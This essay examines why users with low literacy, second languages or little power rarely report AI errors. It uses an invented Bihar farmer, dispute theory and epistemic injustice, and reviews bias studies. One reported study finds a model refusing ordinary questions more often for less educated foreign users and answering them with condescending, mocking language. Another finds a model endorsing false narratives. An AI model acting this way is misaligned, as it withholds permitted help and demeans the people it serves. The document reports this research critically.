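# AI feedback channels for people who cannot articulate technical complaints

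## How a user's bad experience becomes a correction

Organizations that run AI assistants learn about many of the assistants' mistakes from users. A feedback channel is any route by which a user's experience of an AI system reaches a person or process able to correct it, such as a thumbs-down button, a complaint line, or a stored chat log that an engineer later reads. Most of these channels suit people who read well, notice the error and can describe it, but many users cannot do all three. The development organization Digital Green runs FarmerChat, an assistant that has answered millions of questions for hundreds of thousands of smallholder farmers. It takes questions by voice because many of those farmers have limited literacy or are not comfortable typing in their own script (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026, *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture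 Domain*).

In an invented example, a farmer in Bihar, India, grows green gram on two rented plots. She can read numbers and her own name, but little else. Caterpillars are eating the pods, so her nephew opens a voice assistant on his phone and she asks how much of her insecticide to put in a sprayer tank. The assistant answers in warm, fluent Hindi, but gives a third of the dose printed on the bottle. She uses that dose, and most of the caterpillars survive.

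For anyone to correct that dose, the farmer has to notice that something went wrong, attribute it to the assistant, decide to speak up, and express the complaint. The service then has to record and understand what she said, and somebody has to act on it.

A wrong dose is a plausible error. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tested six models on Bengali questions about treating crops, and counted an answer as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the official source. The best model working from memory got 43.64% right. Even with the right passage in front of them, the models produced unsupported chemical content in 4.05% to 7.00% of answers. These were small or cheap models, well behind the strongest of late 2026, but cost pushes advisory services toward small models. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), by Singh, Ganesh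 and colleagues, another Digital Green team, puts the saving from a fine-tuned small model over GPT-4 at 85%.

### Where the complaint gets lost

The correct dose is printed on the bottle, but this farmer can't read well enough to catch the error before spraying, and nothing in the voice gave her cause for doubt. *KrishokTech* (2026), which describes a Bengali advisory service, warns that people with little access to an extension officer (a public farm adviser) may act immediately on fluent but wrong chemical advice. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted the chatbot more did worse on questions it had answered wrongly, while skepticism and digital literacy helped.

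Even people who type fluent English let most errors pass without comment. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI annotators label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem; 12% of the failures were visible and 9% were mixed. Short chats account for part of this, since 63% of all the conversations had a single user turn and so no chance to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts and found far fewer failures, most of them still invisible. The invisible share in that test carries less weight, because it used only single-turn chats, where users had no later message in which to complain. Nobody can tell from a log whether a silent user missed the failure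 or noticed it and let it go, so the 79% covers the first three of the farmer's steps together.

Even if she notices that the spray failed, she still has to work out why, and she has little reason to suspect the assistant. *Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) examines why farmers in East Africa believe that much local fertilizer is fake, although several studies have found nearly all of it good. Its explanation, worked out in a learning model and simulations, is that good and bad fertilizer produce overlapping harvests, so a farmer can mistake bad luck or bad management for a bad product. In the Bihar case, the same overlap would make bad advice hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right dose clears the caterpillars seven times in ten and the weak dose four times in ten. A failed spray is then twice as likely after the weak dose (six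 in ten against three in ten). If she began with a 5% suspicion that the advice was wrong, one failure should raise it to just under 10%. Rain, a clogged nozzle or a dishonest dealer may easily seem more likely.

If she does suspect the assistant, she still has to decide whether to complain. Complaining won't bring back the pods, and she may fear looking foolish in front of her nephew or losing a service she still needs. More comfortable users are often reluctant too. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what keeps people from giving chatbots good feedback, tended to withdraw rather than try a more targeted correction when the system kept missing their goal.

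The user then needs words for the problem and a way to submit them. She can't use a text form, and a thumbs-down icon works only if she knows what it does and the answer is still on the screen days later. She would probably say aloud that the medicine didn't work, which is true but gives a maintainer little to act on. A usable report lets a maintainer find the failed answer and tell what was wrong with it. Here, that means including the conversation, the product, the dose she heard and the dose on the label. She knows most of this but has no reason to guess that anyone needs it.

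Speech recognition can also garble a spoken complaint. Its accuracy is usually measured by word error rate, the number of words the software swaps, drops or adds as a share of the words spoken. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) compared up to ten systems on 10,934 farm recordings and found that the lowest error rate was 16.2% in Hindi and 35.1% in Odia. Some errors matter far more than others. In FarmerChat's recordings, Digital Green's voice team found green gram transcribed as "mouth" 74 times and the Hindi word for medicine or pesticide (*davā*) transcribed as "claim" (*dāvā*) 335 times, an error that can turn "the pesticide didn't work" into "the claim didn't work."

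About one clip in five had more than one speaker, often because a relative or extension worker was talking while operating the app for the farmer. Such a helper is an intermediary, a person who uses a service or complains on another's behalf. Software that returns a single transcript can mix the intermediary's words with the farmer's. The garbled text then goes to the advisory model just as a clean transcript would, and the farmer gets what Singh and colleagues call "a confident answer to a question nobody asked."

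These findings are about spoken questions, but complaints made over the same phones would presumably fare about the same, with most getting through. The point of the recording was lost in 6% of quiet clips and 10% of the noisiest, as assessed by a language model. Isolating the farmer's voice and correcting farm vocabulary cut word errors on multi-speaker audio by 32% to 42% with three cloud systems. The team has also designed a stage to catch failed transcripts but has not yet measured how well it works.

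Last, someone has to correct the answer. At Digital Green, experts mark the faulty parts of an answer and write a corrected version. They agree with one another on dosages more than 90% of the time, so a wrong dose that reaches them has a good chance of being fixed, but getting it to them is harder. The fine-tuning paper describes a team of four reviewers and a queue ordered by how common a question is, how novel or ambiguous it is, how low the model's confidence was, and whether an earlier reviewer flagged it. Farmers' complaints are not among the criteria. If many people ask about caterpillars on green gram, a reviewer may see the answer and fix the dose without any farmer having complained. If the question is rare and the model answered it confidently, it may wait a long time for review.

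Losses compound along this chain. If half of the remaining cases survive each of the six steps, one in 64 ends in a correction, and perfecting any single step raises that only to one in 32.

### Low literacy, second languages and marginalization

Three kinds of user often appear under one heading, such as "underserved," though they get stuck in different places.

A low-literacy user is a person who cannot comfortably read or write the text that a service uses, whatever their knowledge of the subject. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* cites UNESCO figures showing that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still used that total this September. UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives an adult literacy rate of 88%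 worldwide, up from 86% in 2015, and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa. Such rates are based only on whether a person can read and write a simple sentence about daily life. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) points out that passing this test doesn't mean that someone can follow health instructions or fill out a job application. The number of people who couldn't use a pesticide label or a complaint form must therefore be well above 739 million.

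Low literacy mainly prevents users from noticing errors when checking requires reading, and from describing them when the feedback channel requires text. It need not impair their judgment. A farmer with thirty years of spraying experience may know at once that a dose is absurd but be unable to type a complaint.

Second-language users may read and write very well in their own language but not in the language of the service. They can miss a wrong shade of meaning in an answer, but they tend to have the most trouble expressing the problem and being understood. A precise complaint can become vague in translation or reach a reviewer who doesn't know the language it was written in. People who speak their mother tongue to software that handles it badly face the same obstacle, as the gap between Hindi and Odia suggests.

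Users are marginalized when other people have power over them or give their word less weight. This tends to keep them from speaking up and, when they do speak, to keep others from acting on what they said. A migrant care worker who reads fluently may spot a dangerous answer from her employer's scheduling assistant and keep quiet because the employer can fire her.

*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) suggests that social pressure can keep people from answering questions even when they don't have to read. The field study asked 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar ten questions, some about contraception and household control. When a local volunteer read the questions aloud, the women answered only 46% of them on average, the lowest share of any format. When an automated voice asked them over the phone,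 they answered 74%. The women weren't randomly assigned to formats and only four volunteers ran the read-aloud interviews, so the volunteers' manner may explain some of the gap, but low literacy can't easily explain it.

Many people, quite possibly including the invented farmer, belong to more than one of these groups, but the groups need different remedies. A microphone button greatly helps the farmer who can't type, but it doesn't help the care worker who is afraid.

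### Signals that users give and signals that services infer

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a spoken comment or a complaint. Implicit feedback is a judgment the service infers from what the user does next, such as rephrasing, correcting or leaving.

Explicit feedback is clear but very rare. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant. They found 65 presses of the dislike button and 199 complaints in the chat, compared with 4,773 rephrased questions and 10,337 repeated ones. They suggest that users rarely press the button because it does almost nothing for the task at hand and brings them little immediate benefit.

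Implicit feedback is attractive here because users do not have to decide to complain or find the words to do so, but it is ambiguous. If the farmer asks the same question again the next morning, the first answer may have been wrong, she may have forgotten the number, or she may be about to spray the second plot. If she never returns, she may have been satisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two problems: a missing reaction does not imply a bad answer, and some answers are more likely than others to draw reactions, regardless of their quality.

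Rules for interpreting behavior also depend on assumptions about the user. Hong and colleagues flag a user as skimming when the next message comes within 30 seconds and too soon for the length of the answer, with thresholds set from cases that preceded a dislike. This makes sense for people reading a screen, but someone who listens to the answer, or waits while a nephew reads it aloud, will reply after quite different intervals. A rule tuned on readers would probably misjudge both.

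### Repairing a service and training a model

A user's report can help repair one service or train a model. To repair a service, a maintainer needs to find the bad answer and know what is wrong with it, and a single usable report may be enough. When Digital Green's reviewers correct a dose, for example, the corrected answer is the repair. Training a model takes a large number of judgments in a uniform format, but each one only has to state which answer is better. The farmer's account of her caterpillars is therefore valuable for repair but adds very little as a single training example.

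Digital Green used its experts' corrected answers to fine-tune a small model, and the share of verified facts it recalled rose from 26.2% to 50.3%. Users' own remarks can also help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model revised with and without user feedback, and the feedback led to significantly more fixes of the specific problem. But when only the feedback had made a fix possible, AI judges frequently picked the worse answer. A team that relies on such judges could wrongly conclude that its users' complaints are useless.

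The best-known way of training on judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer or that a model of their judgments scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a basic recipe that starts from a language model already able to follow questions.

1. Raters, the people who compare or score model answers to produce training data, see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one.
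2. Engineers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, so that the preferred answers tend to score higher. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers limit how far it can drift from its starting point, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want.

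Preference training does not require the chosen answer to be right. Lambert notes that it is often just the better of those on offer, so two answers that give wrong doses can still form a usable training pair, and a rater who has never handled a sprayer may choose the one that sounds clearer. He describes RLHF as largely about style and subtle preference, and as one part of a longer process that now includes separate training on tasks with checkable answers.

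Users can enter this process when a product asks them to choose between two answers or offers a thumbs up or down. Choosing between two long written answers requires reading, which again shuts out the farmer. Some companies train models on these choices, while others use them only for evaluation. Professional workforces produce this kind of data for the most popular models, though AI judges now supply part of it. The balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much a user's thumbs-down counts.

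## Theories of why harm goes unreported

Social scientists and philosophers were studying why injured people stay silent long before chatbots were widely used. Their theories address different stages between an error, such as a wrong dose, and its correction, and they suggest different remedies.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes the steps by which an injury becomes a legal dispute. The injured person must first see the experience as an injury (naming). She must then hold some person or organization at fault and believe that something could be done about it (blaming). Next, she must take the grievance to whoever she thinks is responsible and ask for a remedy (claiming). A dispute begins if that party refuses or stalls.

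One example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation, only after they came to see their condition as a problem. Before that, even a very helpful claims office would have received no claims.

Felstiner and colleagues argue that most potential disputes end early, because people don't perceive the injury or because they complain to friends and never approach the party responsible. The paper proposes a research framework without testing it, but the same reasoning applies to feedback channels. A voice button or a free phone line makes it easier to complain, but it doesn't help a farmer who hasn't noticed the AI's error or who blames the weather for the damage.

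They also suspect that reforms aimed at the last step can widen inequality, because small claims courts and fee waivers help people who already have a dispute, and those people may be mostly the better off. The same could happen with an AI assistant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong dose harms 100 farmers who read well and 100 who don't. Forty of the good readers trace the damage to the assistant, but only ten of the others do. If a quarter of the farmers who trace it complain, the service receives complaints from ten good readers and two or three of the others. A better form that doubles the complaint rate raises those numbers to 20 and five. Farmers who don't read well still make up only a fifth of the complainants, and no form can bring in more than ten of them, because only ten know the assistant was involved.

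Asking people about problems can uncover harm at an earlier stage than improving complaint forms can. Felstiner and colleagues mention retailers who ask customers whether they have complaints. They also describe a Chicago television program on which a woman told how she had won damages after police strip-searched her over a traffic citation. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. A follow-up call asking whether the caterpillars died might prompt the farmer in the same way, as might a radio announcement that the assistant had been giving weak doses. But asking about an injury can change what people perceive, so a service shouldn't pool solicited complaints with unprompted ones.

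People who expect less may also complain less. Felstiner and colleagues note that better-off consumers are more dissatisfied with what they buy, and suggest that this is because they expect more, not because they get worse goods. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury. A farmer who is used to poor advice, or who assumes she misheard the dose, may feel she has nothing to complain about. A low number of complaints from poor users is therefore weak evidence that they are getting good answers.

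The steps are less orderly in practice than on paper. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* reviewed 572 articles that use or cite the framework and found that the people around the injured person, along with the institutional and cultural setting, do much to determine which experiences move from one step to the next. Felstiner and colleagues had already called the process unstable. For example, the farmer may blame herself at first, then blame the assistant the next day after her nephew reads her the label.

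### Leaving or speaking

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguishes two responses to dissatisfaction: exit, which means quitting an organization or switching to a competing product, and voice, which means pressing for change from within. Loyalty affects the choice because people who feel attached to an organization are slower to leave it and may try harder to improve it.

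When users leave, a provider can tell that something is wrong but not what. If a farmer stops using the assistant after it gives her a bad pesticide dose and goes back to asking the dealer, the provider does not learn about the dose from her. Leaving a free app is easy, while complaining takes effort, so one would expect few complaints from users who have an alternative. Chat logs can show that a user left, but seldom why.

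Which users leave a service matters as much as how many leave. Hirschman's chapter "How Monopoly Can be Comforted by Competition" argues that a monopoly can benefit when competitors draw away its critics. If the customers who care most about quality leave first, a poor provider keeps those who complain least. In the farmer's district, the neighbors who can read a label or afford an agronomist would be the most likely both to catch the wrong dose and to leave. Complaints per user could then fall while the answers stayed just as bad, and a team tracking that number might conclude that the service had improved.

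### Missing credibility and missing concepts

Neither theory explains much about people who speak up but are not believed or understood. The philosopher Miranda Fricker defines epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone specifically as a knower, and she describes two main forms.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) gives the example of prejudice against a speaker's accent. She thinks prejudice tends to lower a speaker's credibility a little rather than make the hearer reject a plausible statement outright, but sometimes a little is enough to make him disbelieve her. She excludes mistakes made without prejudice, even careless ones. It is therefore not testimonial injustice in this sense when software turns a farmer's "pesticide" into "claim", but it is when a reviewer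 assumes that women who can't read must have measured wrongly. A service could test for such prejudice by having different speakers record the same complaint and comparing how often reviewers follow it up.

Prejudice can also operate before anyone speaks. *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2017) discusses philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example of a list of expert witnesses that nobody has updated, so the same white men keep testifying. Fricker calls this pre-emptive testimonial injustice, because the people missing from the list are excluded before they can testify. A user panel recruited by email would exclude the farmer in the same way.

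Hermeneutical injustice arises when a group has had too little part in shaping a society's shared concepts, so its members struggle to explain important experiences to themselves or to others. *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping* (Clanchy, 2026) retells Fricker's best-known example, the case of Carmita Wood. In 1974 Wood quit her job at Cornell University because a professor kept touching her. When an official asked why she had resigned, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and he rejected her claim for unemployment benefits. She then went to a women's group, which came up with the term "sexual harassment."

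A new technology may leave many users in a similar position. Someone who doesn't know that software can fluently make things up may only be able to explain a bad answer as "I must have asked it wrong." If so, discussion among users could help more than another feedback box, since a group found the words for Wood's experience.

Fricker's second example, in *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), is Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, whom a religious fanatic is stalking. Joe is educated and middle-class, understands exactly what is happening, and could explain it to almost anyone, but the police form has no box for it. Fricker places Wood and Joe at opposite ends of a range, with most real cases between them.

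### Three hard cases

Suppose farmers in a district in Bihar have a word for caterpillars that drop off a plant after spraying and climb back the next day. A local agronomist would take the word as a hint that the dose was weak. With her nephew's help, a farmer has named the harm, blamed the AI assistant and made a claim. But the assistant's feedback form offers only "wrong answer," "hard to understand" and "other," so her nephew ticks "other" and the report leaves out the farmers' word.

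Felstiner and colleagues anticipate this kind of loss when they describe courts that turn a personal situation into an instance of a general category and ignore the rest. Fricker's work helps explain why the loss falls more heavily on people whose groups had little say in the categories. She cites Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, who find the same pattern in medicine, where most patients can describe their illness well in everyday words but those words play little or no role in clinical decisions. Designers can't foresee every local word, so adding boxes won't solve the problem, but keeping the recording and sending it to someone who speaks the dialect might.

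A user who is satisfied with a wrong answer is harder for a feedback channel to reach. She has not recognized any harm, so Felstiner and colleagues would expect no complaint, and she does not face Hirschman's choice between leaving and speaking. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* makes a similar point about surveys of disputes, which cannot record many of the injuries that people never perceive.

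Hermeneutical injustice doesn't describe her case well either. She understands what a dose is and lacks only the correct number, and Fricker distinguishes missing knowledge from missing concepts. Her case is closer to what Fricker, following David Coady, calls distributive epistemic injustice, which means getting less than one's fair share of something like expert advice. Fricker's 2007 chapter also gives an example of misplaced trust, in which an overworked family doctor gets questions that call for a specialist and his patients believe his answers because he is their only source. The doctor knows that he may be misleading them, but an AI assistant may give no warning that its answer could be wrong.

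A feedback channel that relies on users to report dissatisfaction cannot find those who don't realize they were harmed. Felstiner and colleagues observe that a researcher could identify buyers hurt by unfair home loans by inspecting the loan documents. Similarly, experts could check a sample of AI answers against product labels, including answers that users liked.

The third user has no other service to turn to, so she has the most to lose by annoying the provider. This may keep her silent, and field studies of complaint offices do find people who fear reprisal. Without that fear, one might expect her to complain more, because voice is the only active response left in Hirschman's scheme when a user cannot leave. Felstiner and colleagues offer a second reason for silence, which is that a grievance requires some belief that a remedy is possible. She may well keep using a service she distrusts,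 so her continued use is weak evidence of quality, and it would be a mistake to count it as loyalty.

### When the listener lacks the concept

The main reply to Fricker is that marginalized people often understand their situation well but their listeners don't. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, uses the term "hermeneutical dissent" for cases where such groups have made their own concepts, and reports the criticism that Fricker's account ignores or rules out this possibility. Medina, in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, argues that a society contains many publics, each with several voices, and that listeners share responsibility for understanding them. Even Wood may not have been very confused, since she knew to take her problem to a feminist group.

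Kristie Dotson uses the term contributory injustice for cases where a marginalized person has the concepts to explain their experience but isn't understood because a more powerful listener refuses to learn them. Gaile Pohlhaus calls this refusal willful hermeneutical ignorance. Clanchy illustrates it with Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which a carpenter recovering from a heart attack applies for sickness benefits. An official asks whether he can walk unassisted, raise his arms and dial a telephone. He can, so she concludes that he is fit to work, and she won't listen when he tries to explain about his heart.

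Fricker accepts much of this. In a 2013 paper cited in Bartlett's *Children and Marginalization* (2022), Fricker allows that people may understand an experience and still be unable to communicate it to the institutions that matter. In 2016 she replied that Joe's case had allowed for this from the start, but agreed that the groups in the middle of her range deserved more attention. She still holds that the basic cause is structural. A hearer can try in earnest to understand and still fail, so good-faith listening reduces hermeneutical injustice but does not end it.

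The right remedy depends on which explanation fits the case. If the farmer lacks a concept, explaining common AI errors to her may help. If the reviewers lack it, training her won't help, and the service should teach the reviewers or hire people who already know the local terms. If the reviewers understand the complaint well enough but would rather not deal with it, neither approach will work, and someone outside the team needs the power to make them answer it. Reading a sample of complaints marked "other" with people from the community would help distinguish these cases.

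Taking users' concepts seriously doesn't settle who is right. Romdenh-Romluc, in *Hermeneutical Injustice and the Problem of Authority*, objects that the problem is often competing views of the world rather than a missing concept, which raises the question of whose view should have authority. Complaints about doses are easy to judge because a reviewer can check the label. If the farmer is sure that the insecticide was fake, a maintainer can record that the spray failed without accepting her explanation. A complaint that the assistant was disrespectful can't be checked against a label, and a reviewer from another background may be a poor judge of it.

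Clanchy argues for dropping or working around demands that people explain themselves to get help, and calls such demands hermeneutical gatekeeping. Wood had to make her reasons intelligible to the official only because the state paid nothing to people who quit voluntarily. Under a generous basic income, she could have left without explaining herself. The proposal only partly applies to feedback channels, because correcting a dose, unlike paying a benefit, requires finding out what was wrong. The service can still take over most of the explaining, for instance by attaching the conversation automatically and having an expert look up the product, so the farmer only has to signal that something went wrong.

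Some people also stay silent deliberately. Fricker quotes the writer Alice Walker, whose parents, in the segregated American South, taught their children to treat white people's racism rather like the weather. Fricker suggests that keeping such an understanding within the community could give it solidarity and strength. Users who distrust an institution may have similar reasons not to share their own terms with it, and a friendlier interface wouldn't remove those reasons.

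### Epistemic injustice and generative AI

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends Fricker's ideas to systems that generate text and images. It opens with the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where residents reported discolored, foul-smelling tap water after the city switched its supply to a polluted river. Officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. The residents had named the harm, blamed the right people and complained loudly, so a better complaint form would have made little difference.

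Kay and colleagues identify four ways in which generative AI can contribute to epistemic injustice:

- **Amplified testimonial injustice:** a model repeats prejudiced claims from its training data. In a 2023 test by the company NewsGuard, GPT-3.5 went along with 80 of 100 prompts for false narratives, including one that called grieving families of school-shooting victims paid actors. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test simulated misinformation and didn't record real use.
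- **Manipulative testimonial injustice:** people use a model on purpose to discredit others, as when users of the forum 4chan made racist images with Microsoft's image generator.
- **Hermeneutical ignorance:** a model misrepresents a group because it lacks the cultural understanding to do better. The image generator Midjourney, for example, gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the same broad American grin.
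- **Hermeneutical access injustice:** some groups get worse information than others, or have more trouble getting any. In one study, African American users had difficulty with voice-activated devices unless they changed how they spoke.

These mostly describe what models output, and the examples come from systems now several generations old. They illustrate the categories but can't show how common each problem is today. The paper bears on feedback channels mainly through its remarks about trust. In Fricker's account, the hearer gives the speaker too little credit. Kay and colleagues point out that with AI, the harm also requires people to give the machine too much credit. A maintainer who checks the farmer's complaint by asking another language model could make this mistake.

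Opacity makes such mistakes harder to challenge. Kay and colleagues discuss a prisoner whom COMPAS, a risk-scoring system, wrongly marked down for parole. He gave the human supervisors evidence for his case but stayed in prison. Symons and Alvarado argue that not knowing how the system worked made the decision harder to contest. An assistant that showed the source of each dose would give the farmer's nephew, or a reviewer, something specific to dispute.

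Kay and colleagues favor involving affected groups in AI development and see epistemic justice as a moral argument for it. But they warn that participation may not work when those in charge are willfully ignorant, and that it is not yet well established in the AI industry. They also suggest that developers' safety checks and raters can miss cultural misunderstandings, in which case neither would alert the user to the error.

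People can be harmed by unequal access to information across languages without noticing it. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same question in Turkish and Northern Kurdish about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, and it gave lower death tolls on average in Turkish. They found the discrepancy by comparing the answers, but someone who asks in only one of those languages has nothing to compare the answer with and so no reason to complain.

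## Tests of whether language models serve these users worse

Users can't easily detect unequal treatment, but researchers can test for it by keeping the request the same and changing only who seems to be asking. The results also matter for complaints, because a service that uses a language model to sort them may misread the same people when they ask for help and again when they complain.

### Telling the model who is asking

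*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. One described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, from a small Russian village, who fishes, fixes old cars and writes, "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

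The clearest result comes from biographies that shared the same hobbies and other details but differed in schooling and country. Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.1% for an educated American, 91.7% for a less educated American and 94.8% for an educated Iranian, but only 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. In this comparison, nationality alone did not lower accuracy and little schooling alone lowered it by 2.4 points, but the two together lowered it by about 25 points. On TruthfulQA, Claude's score fell from 78.2% with no biography to 66.2% for the less educated Iranian.

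The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the wording. With a different set of biographies, Claude scored about 80% on science for less educated Iranians. GPT-4 stayed above 95% in the matched comparison and lost two or three points with the other set. Llama 3 dropped from 88.7% to 67.4% even for the educated American, so the presence of an irrelevant biography may be enough to explain its low scores.

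Claude also refused more often. It declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. Refusals counted as incorrect answers, so they explain part of the drop in accuracy. In one case, Claude wouldn't say when ovulation usually occurs because the question was unrelated to the user's interest in fishing and cars, though it answered correctly for everyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, compared with under 1% for educated users. Some of this language imitated broken English.

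A refusal is easy to notice, but a user whose English the assistant has mocked may be more inclined to leave than to complain.

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written biographies are caricatures that may exaggerate the effect. They worry more about memory features, which carry personal details from one conversation to the next. An advisory service could also accidentally recreate the experiment if its standing instructions tell the model that its users are poor farmers with little schooling. One possible cause they suggest is that raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

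For *Native Design Bias* (2024), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues paid 124 native and non-native English speakers to write 12,519 prompts for set tasks. When the models were given only the prompt, the differences between the groups were small and did not always favor the same one. On tasks with a right answer, GPT-4o scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. On predicting the star rating that went with a food review, it scored 77% for native speakers and 84% for non-native speakers, because models tended to overestimate how positive native speakers meant their reviews to be.

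Labels had a much larger effect on Claude 3 Sonnet. When Reusens and colleagues labeled users correctly, the model scored 88% for native speakers and 63% for non-native speakers. When they swapped the labels, the scores were 63% for native speakers and 87% for non-native speakers. The English in the prompts hadn't changed, so the label must have caused the drop. Some of the drop came from a basic misunderstanding, since Sonnet answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian.

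Most participants rated their own English as advanced, so the near-tie without labels is weak evidence about people who struggle to write a sentence.

### Changing how fluent the request is

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested weaker English on a much larger scale. Their dataset, FABLE, holds 190,911 English versions of requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, all for writing tasks such as emails, summaries and stories. A language model translated each request several times at different levels of skill. The levels ran from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, which come from a rubric for grading learners' essays:

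- **Content:** how relevant and well developed the ideas are
- **Organization:** whether the ideas follow a clear order
- **Vocabulary:** range and choice of words
- **Language use:** grammar and sentence construction
- **Mechanics:** spelling, punctuation, capitalization and formatting

Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 versions of user requests to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The weakest version of one request begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate." Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a fluent translation of the original request, so an answer scored well only if it met the user's original need.

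Each one-point rise in a dimension of fluency went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the answer. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of about 0.21 points. Each effect of fluency looks small, but weak writers are usually weak in several ways. If the effects add up, as the statistical model assumes, a request at the bottom of all four dimensions in the analysis would get an answer roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than one at the top.

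The analysis covers four dimensions and leaves out organization, which overlapped too much with the others to separate. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and language use, so poor spelling and punctuation seem to lead to worse answers. Organization made almost no difference in a smaller comparison, on three models, of requests with matching meanings.

Models rarely reproduced a user's misspellings, but in a test of three models, requests with thin content, poor organization or a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the quality gap than higher-level qualities do. That conclusion fits this copying result better than it fits their own quality scores. If a user asked an assistant to draft a complaint, the letter would probably be spelled correctly but be as vague or disordered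 as the request.

There are several reasons for caution:

- A model invented the bad English. Real learners may make different mistakes, or make them in different combinations.
- All the requests began in Chinese. Speakers of Hindi or Swahili carry other habits into English.
- The test stops after the first answer, and a user might recover by explaining again. Zhou and colleagues reply that the extra effort is itself a cost, which seems right, though it is a smaller cost than never getting a good answer.
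- The model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.55 on 100 answers).

The translations may also have lost some details of the original requests, which would lower the grades. Human checkers gave 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, and the less fluent versions scored about as well as the rest, so this probably isn't the main explanation. A larger limitation is that FABLE includes no low-literacy users, since everyone whose requests it uses could type them in their own language.

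### Recognizing accents, dialects and smaller languages

Many low-literacy users will speak their complaints, and software has to transcribe them unless someone listens to the recording. Recent tests show large differences in how well software does this.

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) has the setting closest to a complaint line. It tests 12 open-weight speech recognizers on customer-service calls improvised by 156 people with 14 English accents. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 systems on unscripted phone conversations in Indian languages among 36,691 speakers. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compares 52 open models on 39 African languages. The recordings and scoring rules differ, so the figures below are comparable only within a test.

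| Speech | Word error rate | Recognizer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General American English | 7.1% | Average of 12 | Beck and colleagues |
| African American Vernacular English | 10.1% | Average of 12 | Beck and colleagues |
| Indian English | 13.9% | Average of 12 | Beck and colleagues |
| Singaporean English | 14.8% | Average of 12 | Beck and colleagues |
| Hindi | 6.0% | Gemini 3 Pro | Bhogale and colleagues |
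| Bhojpuri | 18.4% | Gemini 3 Pro | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Maithili | 25.6% | Gemini 3 Pro | Bhogale and colleagues |
| 39 African languages (median) | 34% | Best open model | Muchai and colleagues |

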